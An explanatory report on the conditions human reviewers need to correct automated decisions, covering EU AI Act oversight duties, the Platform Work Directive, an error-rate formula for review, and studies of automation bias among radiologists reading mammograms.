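# Competence, time and institutional authority of the people who oversee automated decisions

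## What a reviewer needs in order to disagree with a system

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use automated systems to recommend decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, whether a mammogram looks suspicious, or how much help a jobseeker should get. Many of these organisations have a person check the recommendation before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers rely on this arrangement, usually called human oversight. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires it for high-risk systems. The *reviewer*, or overseer, is the person who checks a system's outputs and has at least formal authority to change them.

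Human review can improve automated decisions only where the system is wrong and the reviewer disagrees. Whether reviewers disagree in those cases depends a good deal on their employer, who decides how they are trained, what information they see on the screen, how many minutes they have per case, what happens to them if they depart from the system's output, and who makes the final decision.

### One refused loan

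For *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues interviewed 19 experts in and around the German consumer lending industry about loans of up to roughly a million euros. When someone applies, the bank's software combines the bank's own records of income and spending with a credit agency's score, and shows the front-desk adviser a green, yellow or red light. The adviser should generally approve the loan on green and reject it on red. On yellow, the adviser calls in a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and decides largely independently of the software. The software applies rules that the bank's management has chosen. According to the interviewees, it uses no machine learning, though some of the staff who use it call it AI.

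One adviser told the researchers about a couple in which the man had taken a severance offer shortly before retirement. His pension would start in exactly ten months, and the severance pay would easily cover the gap. Under the rules he had no income, so the recommendation would be negative. The adviser had *soft information* about the couple, meaning facts that people learn through conversation or local knowledge and that are hard to turn into data fields. Staff at these banks may act on such information by making an *override*, a decision that departs from the system's output in a single case.

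So here the arrangement can work. It takes little imagination, though, to change the bank around the adviser until the same objection gets lost.

The adviser may not see an error, because having no income is a good reason to refuse most loans. Spotting the exception takes *competence*, the knowledge of the domain and of the system that a reviewer needs to tell a wrong output from a right one. Here the adviser has to know how people finance the months before a pension and that the rules leave out severance pay. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, makes the adviser less likely to catch the error.

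The adviser may also suspect an error but be unable to confirm it, because the severance agreement is not in the file, the couple applied through a website with no free-text field, and twenty other applications are waiting. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), domain experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, points out in *TechDispatch #2/2025* that it takes less time to confirm that a picture shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows an offence.

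An adviser who has the facts may still not object, because an override can be traced to the adviser if the couple defaults, while nobody finds out if the bank refuses a couple who would have repaid. EDPS describes operators who hold back because they fear the consequences, particularly of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct.

Finally, the adviser may object but change nothing, because a manager has to approve every departure from a red light and never does. This adviser lacks *authority*, the recognised power to overrule the system without someone else's permission. An *authority gradient* can have the same result even where the rules give everyone a say. It is a difference in perceived status between two parties that makes the lower-status one reluctant to challenge the other.

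Authority to override one loan decision is also narrower than authority over the software. If the rules misjudge everyone who retires early on severance pay, overriding one refusal leaves the next couple dependent on the next adviser. Fixing the problem for everyone requires a change to the rules or a *suspension*, which means stopping or withdrawing the system for all cases. An adviser rarely has the power to do either, and higher-level bodies may lack it too. In 2020, the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that the external advisory group Ofqual had set up had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. When a bank buys its software, the supplier also holds some of the power over the system. EU law calls the supplier of an AI system the *provider*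 and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*.

### Two accounts of the conditions

The most influential list of conditions comes from philosophy and psychology as much as from computer science. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk, and ask what a person must have in order to do so. They arrive at four requirements:

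- *Causal power*: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on an action and carry it through. Someone who has not slept lacks it, and so does someone whose task is so dull that any normal mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk and gives suitable weight to the other interests at stake.

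Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list of requirements. They think it makes those requirements easier to meet, mainly epistemic access and self-control, and they doubt that an incompetent reviewer could meet them at all.

In assessing a reviewer's causal power, it is useful to distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. A stop button that does not work is a pseudo-option, and so is an objection that everyone ignores by default. An adviser's override is also a pseudo-option if the manager never approves a deviation. It is real but unattractive if the bank docks the adviser's bonus when an override goes badly. The adviser does nothing in either case, but the two problems need different fixes.

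On this account, the first three requirements also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an organisation that withholds one of them has no good grounds to blame the reviewer afterwards. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a task that ended in a drone crash. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. These are self-reports, but they suggest that the requirements depend on one another, since a reviewer who cannot change anything has little reason to study the file.

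Fear of penalties fits the list less well. Sterz and colleagues discuss it under accountability. They expect that having to explain oneself encourages care, but that a reviewer who must file a report after each override, and doubts the explanation will convince anyone, may let a bad output stand. They count this as a problem with the reviewer's intentions, but an adviser who wants both to do right by the couple and to keep the job has decent intentions.

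*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on the four requirements and handles this case better. Its framework divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds if the relevant cues are available and the reviewer notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervention has two preconditions. *Oversight capability* covers the reviewer's permission to act, skill, willingness, accurate understanding of the situation, and coordination with colleagues. *Intervention feasibility* covers how much effort the intervention takes, how often the job calls for it, its financial cost or damage to reputation, how urgent it is, what harm it would do if mistaken, and what the organisation's policies allow.

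A bank can train its advisers, give them full authority, hire only conscientious ones, and still get no overrides because each one takes an afternoon of paperwork. Under the split above, the fault lies in the feasibility of the action, which management can fix.

The framework also allows for more than one reviewer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which involves monitoring aggregate behaviour and retraining or redesigning the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. In their radiology example, a radiologist changes one report, while a clinical lead suspends the AI tool for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. Gaube and colleagues tried their documentation template in four domains, and in a hiring case it revealed a risk that two officially designated overseers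 would each leave the job to the other.

Both accounts are conceptual. They give an organisation a good way to find out what its reviewers lack, but they don't estimate how many more errors reviewers would catch if they had it. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the word "sufficient" vague because a factory robot and an admissions tool require different amounts of knowledge and control.

### When review lowers the error rate

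A reviewer can also be wrong. In another story from Züger and colleagues, an adviser describes a colleague who wanted to turn down a business customer with sound figures because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. If the customer would have repaid, changing the green light to a refusal would be a *false override*, which replaces a correct output with a wrong one.

Whether review helps on balance is a matter of arithmetic. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error that remains after review is

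e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

and this is smaller than *e* only if

e·d > (1 − e)·f.

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more of them than he or she creates. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer with d = 60% corrects 30 of the 50 errors and leaves 20. If f = 2%, the reviewer also spoils 19 of the 950 correct outputs, which makes 39 wrong decisions and lowers the error rate to 3.9%. If f = 4%, the reviewer spoils 38, which makes 58 wrong decisions and raises the error rate to 5.8%. With these figures, review does more harm than good once f exceeds about 3.2%.

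Correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones in any system worth using, so a small *f* (the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overturns) matters as much as a large *d* (the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects). The imbalance grows as systems improve. If the error rate falls to 1% and the reviewer stays as good as before (*d* = 60%, *f* = 2%), about 2.4% of decisions end up wrong, more than twice as many as without review.

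In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. If every disagreement became an override, review would lower the error rate only for a system that was wrong more than about 18% of the time. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a bank or a clinic, because disagreeing on a rating scale is much easier than overturning a decision.

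The formula also shows why the rate of agreement, which most organisations can easily count, is a poor measure of the quality of review. The helpful reviewer with d = 60% and f = 2% agrees with the system about 95% of the time. So does a reviewer who overturns one output in twenty at random and leaves 9.5% of decisions wrong. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone could reflect excellent review or no meaningful review.

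The formula gives every mistake equal weight, although mistakes rarely do equal harm. In the example with f = 4%, review is worthwhile again if one of the system's errors does at least 1.3 times the harm of one of the reviewer's. Using the formula also requires knowing which outputs were wrong. A bank can see which of its borrowers defaulted, but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

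### Which conditions act on which rate

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) distinguishes sensitivity from response bias, two terms from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can detect errors. *Response bias* is the person's tendency to report an error when they perceive some evidence of one.

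Competence, information and time should mainly improve sensitivity, and only an improvement in sensitivity raises *d* while lowering *f*. An adviser who understands severance pay and has the agreement and ten minutes to read it will overturn more bad refusals (a higher *d*) and fewer good ones (a lower *f*).

Penalties affect response bias, which moves *d* and *f* together, so a reviewer who fears the consequences of an override makes fewer overrides, both right and wrong. This can sometimes reduce the remaining error. If the reviewer in the example now objects only when nearly certain, and *d* drops to 30% but *f* drops to 0.2%, the remaining error is 3.7%, slightly lower than before. If the fear is strong enough to push *d* down to 5%, the remaining error is at least 4.75% and the review has almost no benefit. Protection from penalties helps most when reviewers already have good grounds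 for their objections.

A reviewer's authority determines whether their objections take effect. If an organisation lets through only half of them, chosen without regard to merit, it halves both *d* and *f*, and so halves the net effect of review, whether that effect was good or bad. Giving a poor reviewer more authority therefore makes the results worse. A second person can improve the result by blocking bad objections more often than good ones, which is the reason to have a colleague check overrides. Suspending the system affects *e* itself, because it removes the source of the errors, along with all of the system's correct outputs.

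### Where the conditions come apart

European Union law sets out what providers and deployers owe their reviewers. In practice, reviewers who lack one of the conditions for disagreeing with a system usually lack others too, but some settings come close to isolating a single condition. Radiologists of differing experience who are given false AI readings of mammograms show the effect of expertise. Reviewers who see the reasons behind a score show the effect of information, and staff in Polish job centres show what happens when reviewers lack time. The threat of penalties is clearest among nurses and doctors who override a system. Airline cockpits show how status affects challenges to a single decision, while the cases of Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, and a hospital's sepsis alert concern who can suspend a system.

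All of the conditions occur together in consumer lending, small-business lending and breast screening. In screening, *double reading* means that two readers judge each mammogram, *recall* means inviting the woman back for further tests, and *arbitration* means a further review, after the first two readings, to decide whether to recall her.

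## What European Union law requires of overseers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is a regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies directly, without national legislation. Its rules on human oversight apply to AI systems it classifies as *high-risk*. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in an annex, such as judging creditworthiness, screening job applicants and assessing claims to public benefits. They also include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

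Software that only executes rules written by people falls outside the Act's definition of AI, according to one of the Act's recitals (explanatory paragraphs that guide how the articles are interpreted). The traffic-light software that Züger and colleagues found in German banks may therefore not be covered by the Act at all.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) state that a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person checks every output. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* that this is because a reviewer cannot change the system's intended purpose. The AI Act does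 exempt some systems that only prepare for a human decision, but the draft interprets this exemption narrowly. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a tool that refers a person to relevant data could qualify, while one that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation could not. A tool that marks a loan application with a red light is making a recommendation, so it would not qualify.

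Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as the law firm DLA Piper notes, regulates solely automated decisions, which gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process and argue that the article no longer applies. The AI Act, by contrast, makes human oversight one of the organisation's obligations. The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI are still a draft. The comment period ended on 23 June 2026, and IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* found no date for a final version.

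### What the provider has to build

Article 14 puts duties on the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

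- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely, through a stop button or something similar.

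Most of this matches the conditions for disagreement fairly well. Points (a) and (c) cover information and knowledge, (d) is the override, and (e) is a way to stop the whole system. Point (b) is weaker because it requires only awareness of automation bias, and a person can be aware of the bias and still follow a wrong output. A provider could plausibly claim to have met this requirement with a warning in the manual.

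Article 14 covers what the system allows overseers to do. A provider that supplies a working override button has done its part, even if the bank's staff are afraid to use it. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the provider can supply an option, but the deployer is needed to keep it from becoming a pseudo-option.

The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no limit on how many correct outputs they may wrongly change, though it requires oversight to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the screen has an override button, but estimating how often reviewers correct errors and how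 often they create them requires giving them cases with known answers.

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73 allows one of them to be the person operating the system, and says automatic log entries may be enough to show that both checks took place. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate, and these are some of the most obvious uses of the technology. The AI Act has no two-person requirement for systems that assess loan applications or read mammograms.

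### What the deployer has to organise

Article 26(2) states the deployer's main duty to its reviewers in one sentence. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. DLA Piper reads this wording as drawing attention to the deployer's operating environment as well as the provider's design. The Act doesn't define competence, training, authority or support, so readers must infer their meaning from the recitals, the rest of the text and common sense.

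On competence, Recital 91 of the AI Act mentions an adequate level of AI literacy in particular. Article 14(4) gives a better idea of what competence involves, since an overseer who cannot interpret outputs or recognise an anomaly can hardly use the functions that the provider has to supply. The Act does not mention professional qualifications or knowledge of the domain. Still, it would be strange to call someone who knew nothing about lending competent to spot an anomalous loan refusal.

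**Training** is listed separately, which suggests that long experience is not enough. A loan officer with twenty years' experience probably still needs instruction in the particular system. The deployer decides how many hours of training to give, what it covers and how often to repeat it.

**Authority** is the hardest of the four to define. Article 14(4)(d) describes someone who can *decide* to override an output, and an adviser who needs a manager's permission isn't really deciding. On that reading, a bank that names such an adviser as its overseer breaches Article 26(2). But the bank can assign oversight to the manager instead and treat the adviser as an ordinary user of the software. The manager then needs the competence and training, and the bank would struggle to defend a manager who signs off hundreds of refusals without opening a file. Even so, the article does not require the overseer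 to be the person who has met the applicants and holds the soft information.

**Support** does not appear in Article 14(5) or in either recital on overseers, which list only competence, training and authority, so it presumably means something beyond those three. Time is the obvious candidate, along with access to the file, technical help, colleagues to consult and a manager who will back a reasoned override. A regulator could make a good case that a reviewer with 15 seconds per decision lacks the necessary support, although the word is very general.

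*Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle), a law firm's commentary, notes that the AI Act clearly calls for human oversight but is less clear about what users of AI systems have to do. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues more broadly that both laws fall short on the qualitative side of oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

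Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when they carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. This matters most for staffing. Suppose a provider's instructions state that a reviewer needs five minutes per case. Because Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to follow the instructions for use, the five minutes look like a binding minimum. The deployer can reply that time per case is a resource question, which Article 26(3) leaves to it. That reply seems weak if the provider made the five minutes a condition of safe use, because the deployer may choose how to carry out a measure but may not skip it. However, a provider has little commercial reason to write such a condition, since it makes the product more expensive to use.

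Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system as a whole on the basis of the instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

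These duties belong to the organisation. An overseer may have the stop button from Article 14(4)(e), but the Act does not specify who inside the organisation can decide on a lasting suspension, or how a reviewer's suspicion should reach that person. A reviewer who sees thirty similar errors in a week may have the best evidence available to the deployer, and Article 26(5) works only if somebody passes that evidence on. This problem is central to the later cases of Robodebt and a hospital's sepsis alert.

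The fines fall on organisations too. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act operator obligations 2026 compliance guide* gives the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 as €15 million, and Article 99 of the Act raises this to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover if that is more. The same maximum applies to providers that breach Article 14. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and a 2026 amendment extends this relief to somewhat larger firms. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, so a job centre or benefits agency may face much smaller fines than a bank.

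### Time, staffing and protection from penalties

The AI Act sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case, and it doesn't expressly protect a reviewer who overrides the system. It does extend EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. This could help a reviewer who tells the regulator that a bank has assigned untrained staff, but approving a loan the system had flagged red isn't a report of a breach. If the loan defaults and the bank cuts the reviewer's bonus, the reviewer has to rely on ordinary employment law.

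EU legislators did address staffing and protection in another law four months later. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024) covers people who find work through platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, whose software assigns jobs, monitors workers and can lead to workers losing their accounts. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to effectively oversee and evaluate the effects of individual automated decisions. These staff must have the necessary competence, training and authority, expressly including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing their job.

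Here is how the two laws compare on the conditions for disagreement:

| Condition | AI Act, for deployers of high-risk systems | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and training | Required | Required |
| Authority to override | "Authority" required, with override among the functions the provider must enable | Required expressly |
| Staffing and time | At most implied by "support" | Enough staff for effective oversight, no figure for time per case |
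| Protection from penalties | None expressly for overrides | Protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |
| Changing or stopping the system | Deployer must suspend use where it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Platform must act on rights violations or a high risk of discrimination, if necessary by changing or dropping the system |

The directive's wording can support opposite arguments about the AI Act. A bank's lawyer could argue that the legislators plainly knew how to require enough staff and protect overseers, and that they left both out of Article 26. A reviewer's lawyer could answer that "the necessary support" must mean something, and that the directive is good evidence of what EU legislators think effective oversight takes. On staffing, the reviewer's argument seems to me the better one, because having too few staff is a clear lack of support.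 The argument is much harder to make for protection from penalties, because courts don't usually read a specific legal right, such as protection from dismissal, into a word like "support".

The directive does not specify how many overseers are enough. A platform that wants to dismiss an overseer for overriding decisions too often can still give another reason, which the overseer then has to dispute.

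For now, most overseers at platforms can't rely on Article 10. A directive obliges member states to pass national laws, and until they do, an employee generally cannot enforce it against a private employer. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported that all but four member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to the Hungarian news site 444 in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). It adds that about ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the directive.

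Progress elsewhere was slow. In late November, eight states, including Germany, had not even published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The Commission can now open infringement proceedings, which may lead to fines from the EU's Court of Justice. The court does impose such fines, but the process takes years. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing the whistleblower directive late.

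### New dates, a weaker literacy duty and a draft standard

The AI Act's duties on oversight do not apply yet either. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the annex, including lending, hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as a medical device that reads mammograms. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had been slow to set up their authorities.

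Many systems will remain exempt even after these dates, because the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market or in service when the rules start only if someone later makes significant changes to its design. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could go on using it without having any duties to its reviewers under Article 26. For systems intended for use by public authorities, however, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

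The Omnibus does not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. For AI in regulated products, though, it lets the Commission limit certain requirements, including those in Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission cannot limit Article 26 in this way. A hospital would therefore still have to ensure that its radiologists have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, even if medical device law replaced some of the manufacturer's obligations.

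The change to Article 4 affects reviewers more directly. The article covers AI literacy for all AI systems, high-risk or not. It used to require providers and deployers to *ensure* that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The new text requires them to take measures to *support its development* and specifies that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The recitals cite feedback that the old duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

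This should affect reviewers of high-risk systems less than it seems to, because the new sentence about guarantees limits only the duty in Article 4. Article 26(2) still requires the person assigned to have the necessary competence. A deployer might try to argue that the two duties should be read together, since Recital 91 describes competence partly in terms of AI literacy. People who check systems outside the high-risk class probably lose more, because Article 26(2) doesn't cover them and Article 4 was the main provision that did.

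Technical standards will fill in some of the detail of providers' duties. A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for comment until 7 October. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes it as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which the Act calls providers. If a provider follows a finished standard of this kind, its system can be legally presumed to meet the matching design requirements. The presumption doesn't cover a deployer's duties under Article 26.

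The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition, gives some idea of how the draft treats overseers. It lists clauses on overload and conflict, on reviewing who holds which oversight assignment, and on training material. It also separates disregarding an output, overriding it and reversing it, which people tend to lump together. One clause covers *testing* for automation bias, which could require more of a provider than the awareness in Article 14(4)(b). But only the part on remote biometric identification has headings for reviewer competency requirements and for mechanisms to keep reviewers independent of each other. No heading deals with a reviewer's pay, discipline or job security.

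The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on deployers' duties under Article 26, but sets no deadline for them. The Commission must pay particular attention to small firms, local public authorities and the sectors most affected. The German technology association VDE expected guidelines clarifying some of these duties to appear in 2026.

### What a bank would have to document for a credit reviewer

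Suppose one of the German banks replaces its fixed rules with a model that a provider trained on past loans, and starts using it in January 2028. The model gives 60 red lights a day, and four risk analysts review them.

The main documentation duty comes from Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. VDE confirms that these deployers include banks that use AI to check creditworthiness. The assessment must describe, among other things, the bank's human oversight, internal governance and complaint mechanisms (DLA Piper). Where the bank's data protection assessment already covers a point, the Omnibus allows a cross-reference. Article 26(2) does not itself require a file on each analyst, but a bank that wants to be able to show a regulator that it complies would probably keep something like the following for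 each one. The details are invented.

| Subject | What the bank might record | Related provision |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Four years in consumer lending, and a passed test on interpreting the score and on cases the model handles badly | Article 26(2) |
| Training | Two days on the provider's material, with the date and content, and a refresher after each major update | Article 26(2) |
| Authority | May approve any loan up to €50,000 against a red light, without a second signature | Articles 14(4)(d) and 26(2) |
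| Support | 15 reviews a day at about 30 minutes each, access to bank statements, permission to phone the applicant | Article 26(2) |
| Suspension | Whom the analyst alerts to a pattern of errors, who can stop the model, who informs the provider and the regulator | Article 26(5) |
| Logs | The system's automatic logs, which the bank keeps with its financial records | Article 26(6) |
| Applicants | The notice telling applicants that the bank uses a high-risk AI system in the decision | Article 26(11) |

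The suspension entry would matter if the analyst noticed that the model kept refusing people who retire early on severance pay. If the pattern points to age discrimination, fundamental rights are at risk, and the bank has to suspend the model and report the problem. A bank that follows the governance rules in financial services law counts as having met the duty to *monitor* the system, but this concession covers only monitoring, so the duty to suspend appears to remain.

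The AI Act's vagueness would do the most harm in the entry on support. If the model gave 600 red lights a day and the bank still had four analysts, each would have 150 reviews a day and about three minutes for each one. The bank could record that, and a regulator who thought three minutes too short would have no figure in the Act to cite. The bank could also add an entry stating that a default on a loan approved through a reasoned override won't count against the analyst's bonus or appraisal, though the Act doesn't expressly require this.

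## How expertise changes the response to false AI readings of mammograms

Because the AI Act doesn't define competence, employers can most easily record years in the job instead. Breast radiology is a good field for testing how much that experience helps, because researchers can pair a mammogram whose correct reading they know with a wrong AI reading, then compare how radiologists with different levels of experience respond.

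### Twelve wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that for most purposes runs from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (very probably cancer). With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the system was a sham. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

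| Experience | Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal. It also reports that the very experienced readers had more than 15 years' experience on average.

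When the AI's suggestion was right, accuracy differed by less than three percentage points between the experience groups, so a head of department who mostly sees cases the software gets right would struggle to tell inexperienced radiologists from veterans. When the suggestion was wrong, the veterans gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced radiologists, but still misrated over half of those mammograms.

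These figures can be put into the earlier formula for whether review lowers the error rate. The last column is *d* (errors corrected), and subtracting the column before it from 100% gives *f* (correct outputs spoiled), which is about 20%, 19% and 18%. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the set of 40, about 38% of the inexperienced readers' ratings end up wrong, compared with 36% for the moderately experienced and 29% for the very experienced. Only the very experienced readers do better than someone who accepts every suggestion, who would be wrong 30% of the time. This is a harsh way to score radiologists, because choosing a neighbouring BI-RADS category often does the woman no harm.

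The gap between the groups may not be an effect of experience. The most experienced group had only five people, and people who have read mammograms for 15 years differ from beginners in other ways too. Some of those who were bad at reading mammograms will have left the job, and a senior doctor may find it easier to contradict a computer.

The experiment also compares right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the same readers would have done with no advice. If the beginners would have rated 40% of the 12 mammograms correctly on their own, the false suggestions lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points, but if they would have rated 75% correctly, the drop was 55 points. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, praises the comparison within each reader but warns against applying the numbers directly to practice, because the readers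 were responding to a simulated product.

### False alarms and false all-clears

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) have since supplied the missing baseline in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read the same 60 with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included mammograms showing 14 cancers that the tool had missed and mammograms of 14 healthy women it had flagged.

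Of the cancers that the tool missed, the median reader caught 71% when working alone and 39% when using the tool. The readers were experienced professionals who had already read the same images once, and the main difference was that the software had now failed to mark the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated on fewer points per second in these cases, 0.44 compared with 0.47. This suggests a less thorough search, but the change is small and probably doesn't account for the whole drop.

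False alarms did no such damage. The median share of wrongly flagged healthy women whom readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39% with the tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the tool placed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did with the tool. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. But readers recalled fewer women in both sets of cases in the second round, so part of what Taib and colleagues measured may be a general shift towards fewer recalls, which helps healthy women but hurts women with cancer.

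The test set was also much harder for the software than ordinary screening, since the tool was wrong in nearly half the cases. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers judged 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and a commercial tool improved their overall ability to distinguish those with cancer from those without.

Taib and colleagues had no group of beginners, so their study can't show whether experience helped. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readers with different levels of experience, though on brain scans. Nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI, and some of the scans carried false AI findings. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false findings unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from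 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

Experience may therefore protect better against a false alarm than against a false all-clear. A false alarm points to a particular spot, and a radiologist who has seen hundreds of harmless spots can dismiss it. A false all-clear gives the radiologist no spot to judge, so they have to search the whole image as though the software weren't there. This is compatible with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that beginners leaned more heavily than the other two groups towards suggestions that were too high. However, the pattern comes from three small studies with different tasks, and larger work on chest X-rays suggests the opposite about which kind of error does more harm.

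### Years in the job and the benefit from AI

That larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), analysed how 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without AI. For each of 15 conditions, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far it was from the best available answer. If that answer was 80 and a radiologist said 60 alone and 75 with AI, the AI had reduced the error by 15 points.

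Some radiologists gained from the AI and others got worse. Yu and colleagues tested whether having more than six years' experience, specialising in chest imaging, or having used AI tools before predicted who would gain. None of the three did. When they combined all three, the radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.070 points on average, and those predicted to gain less improved by 0.091.

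Skill didn't predict the gain either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and gain on another, the overall relationship was not statistically significant. A simpler analysis of the data does show weaker radiologists gaining most, but some of that apparent gain is due to chance, because a radiologist who happens to misjudge an X-ray will probably do better on the same X-ray the next time, with or without help. Radiologists who were better without AI generally remained better with it.

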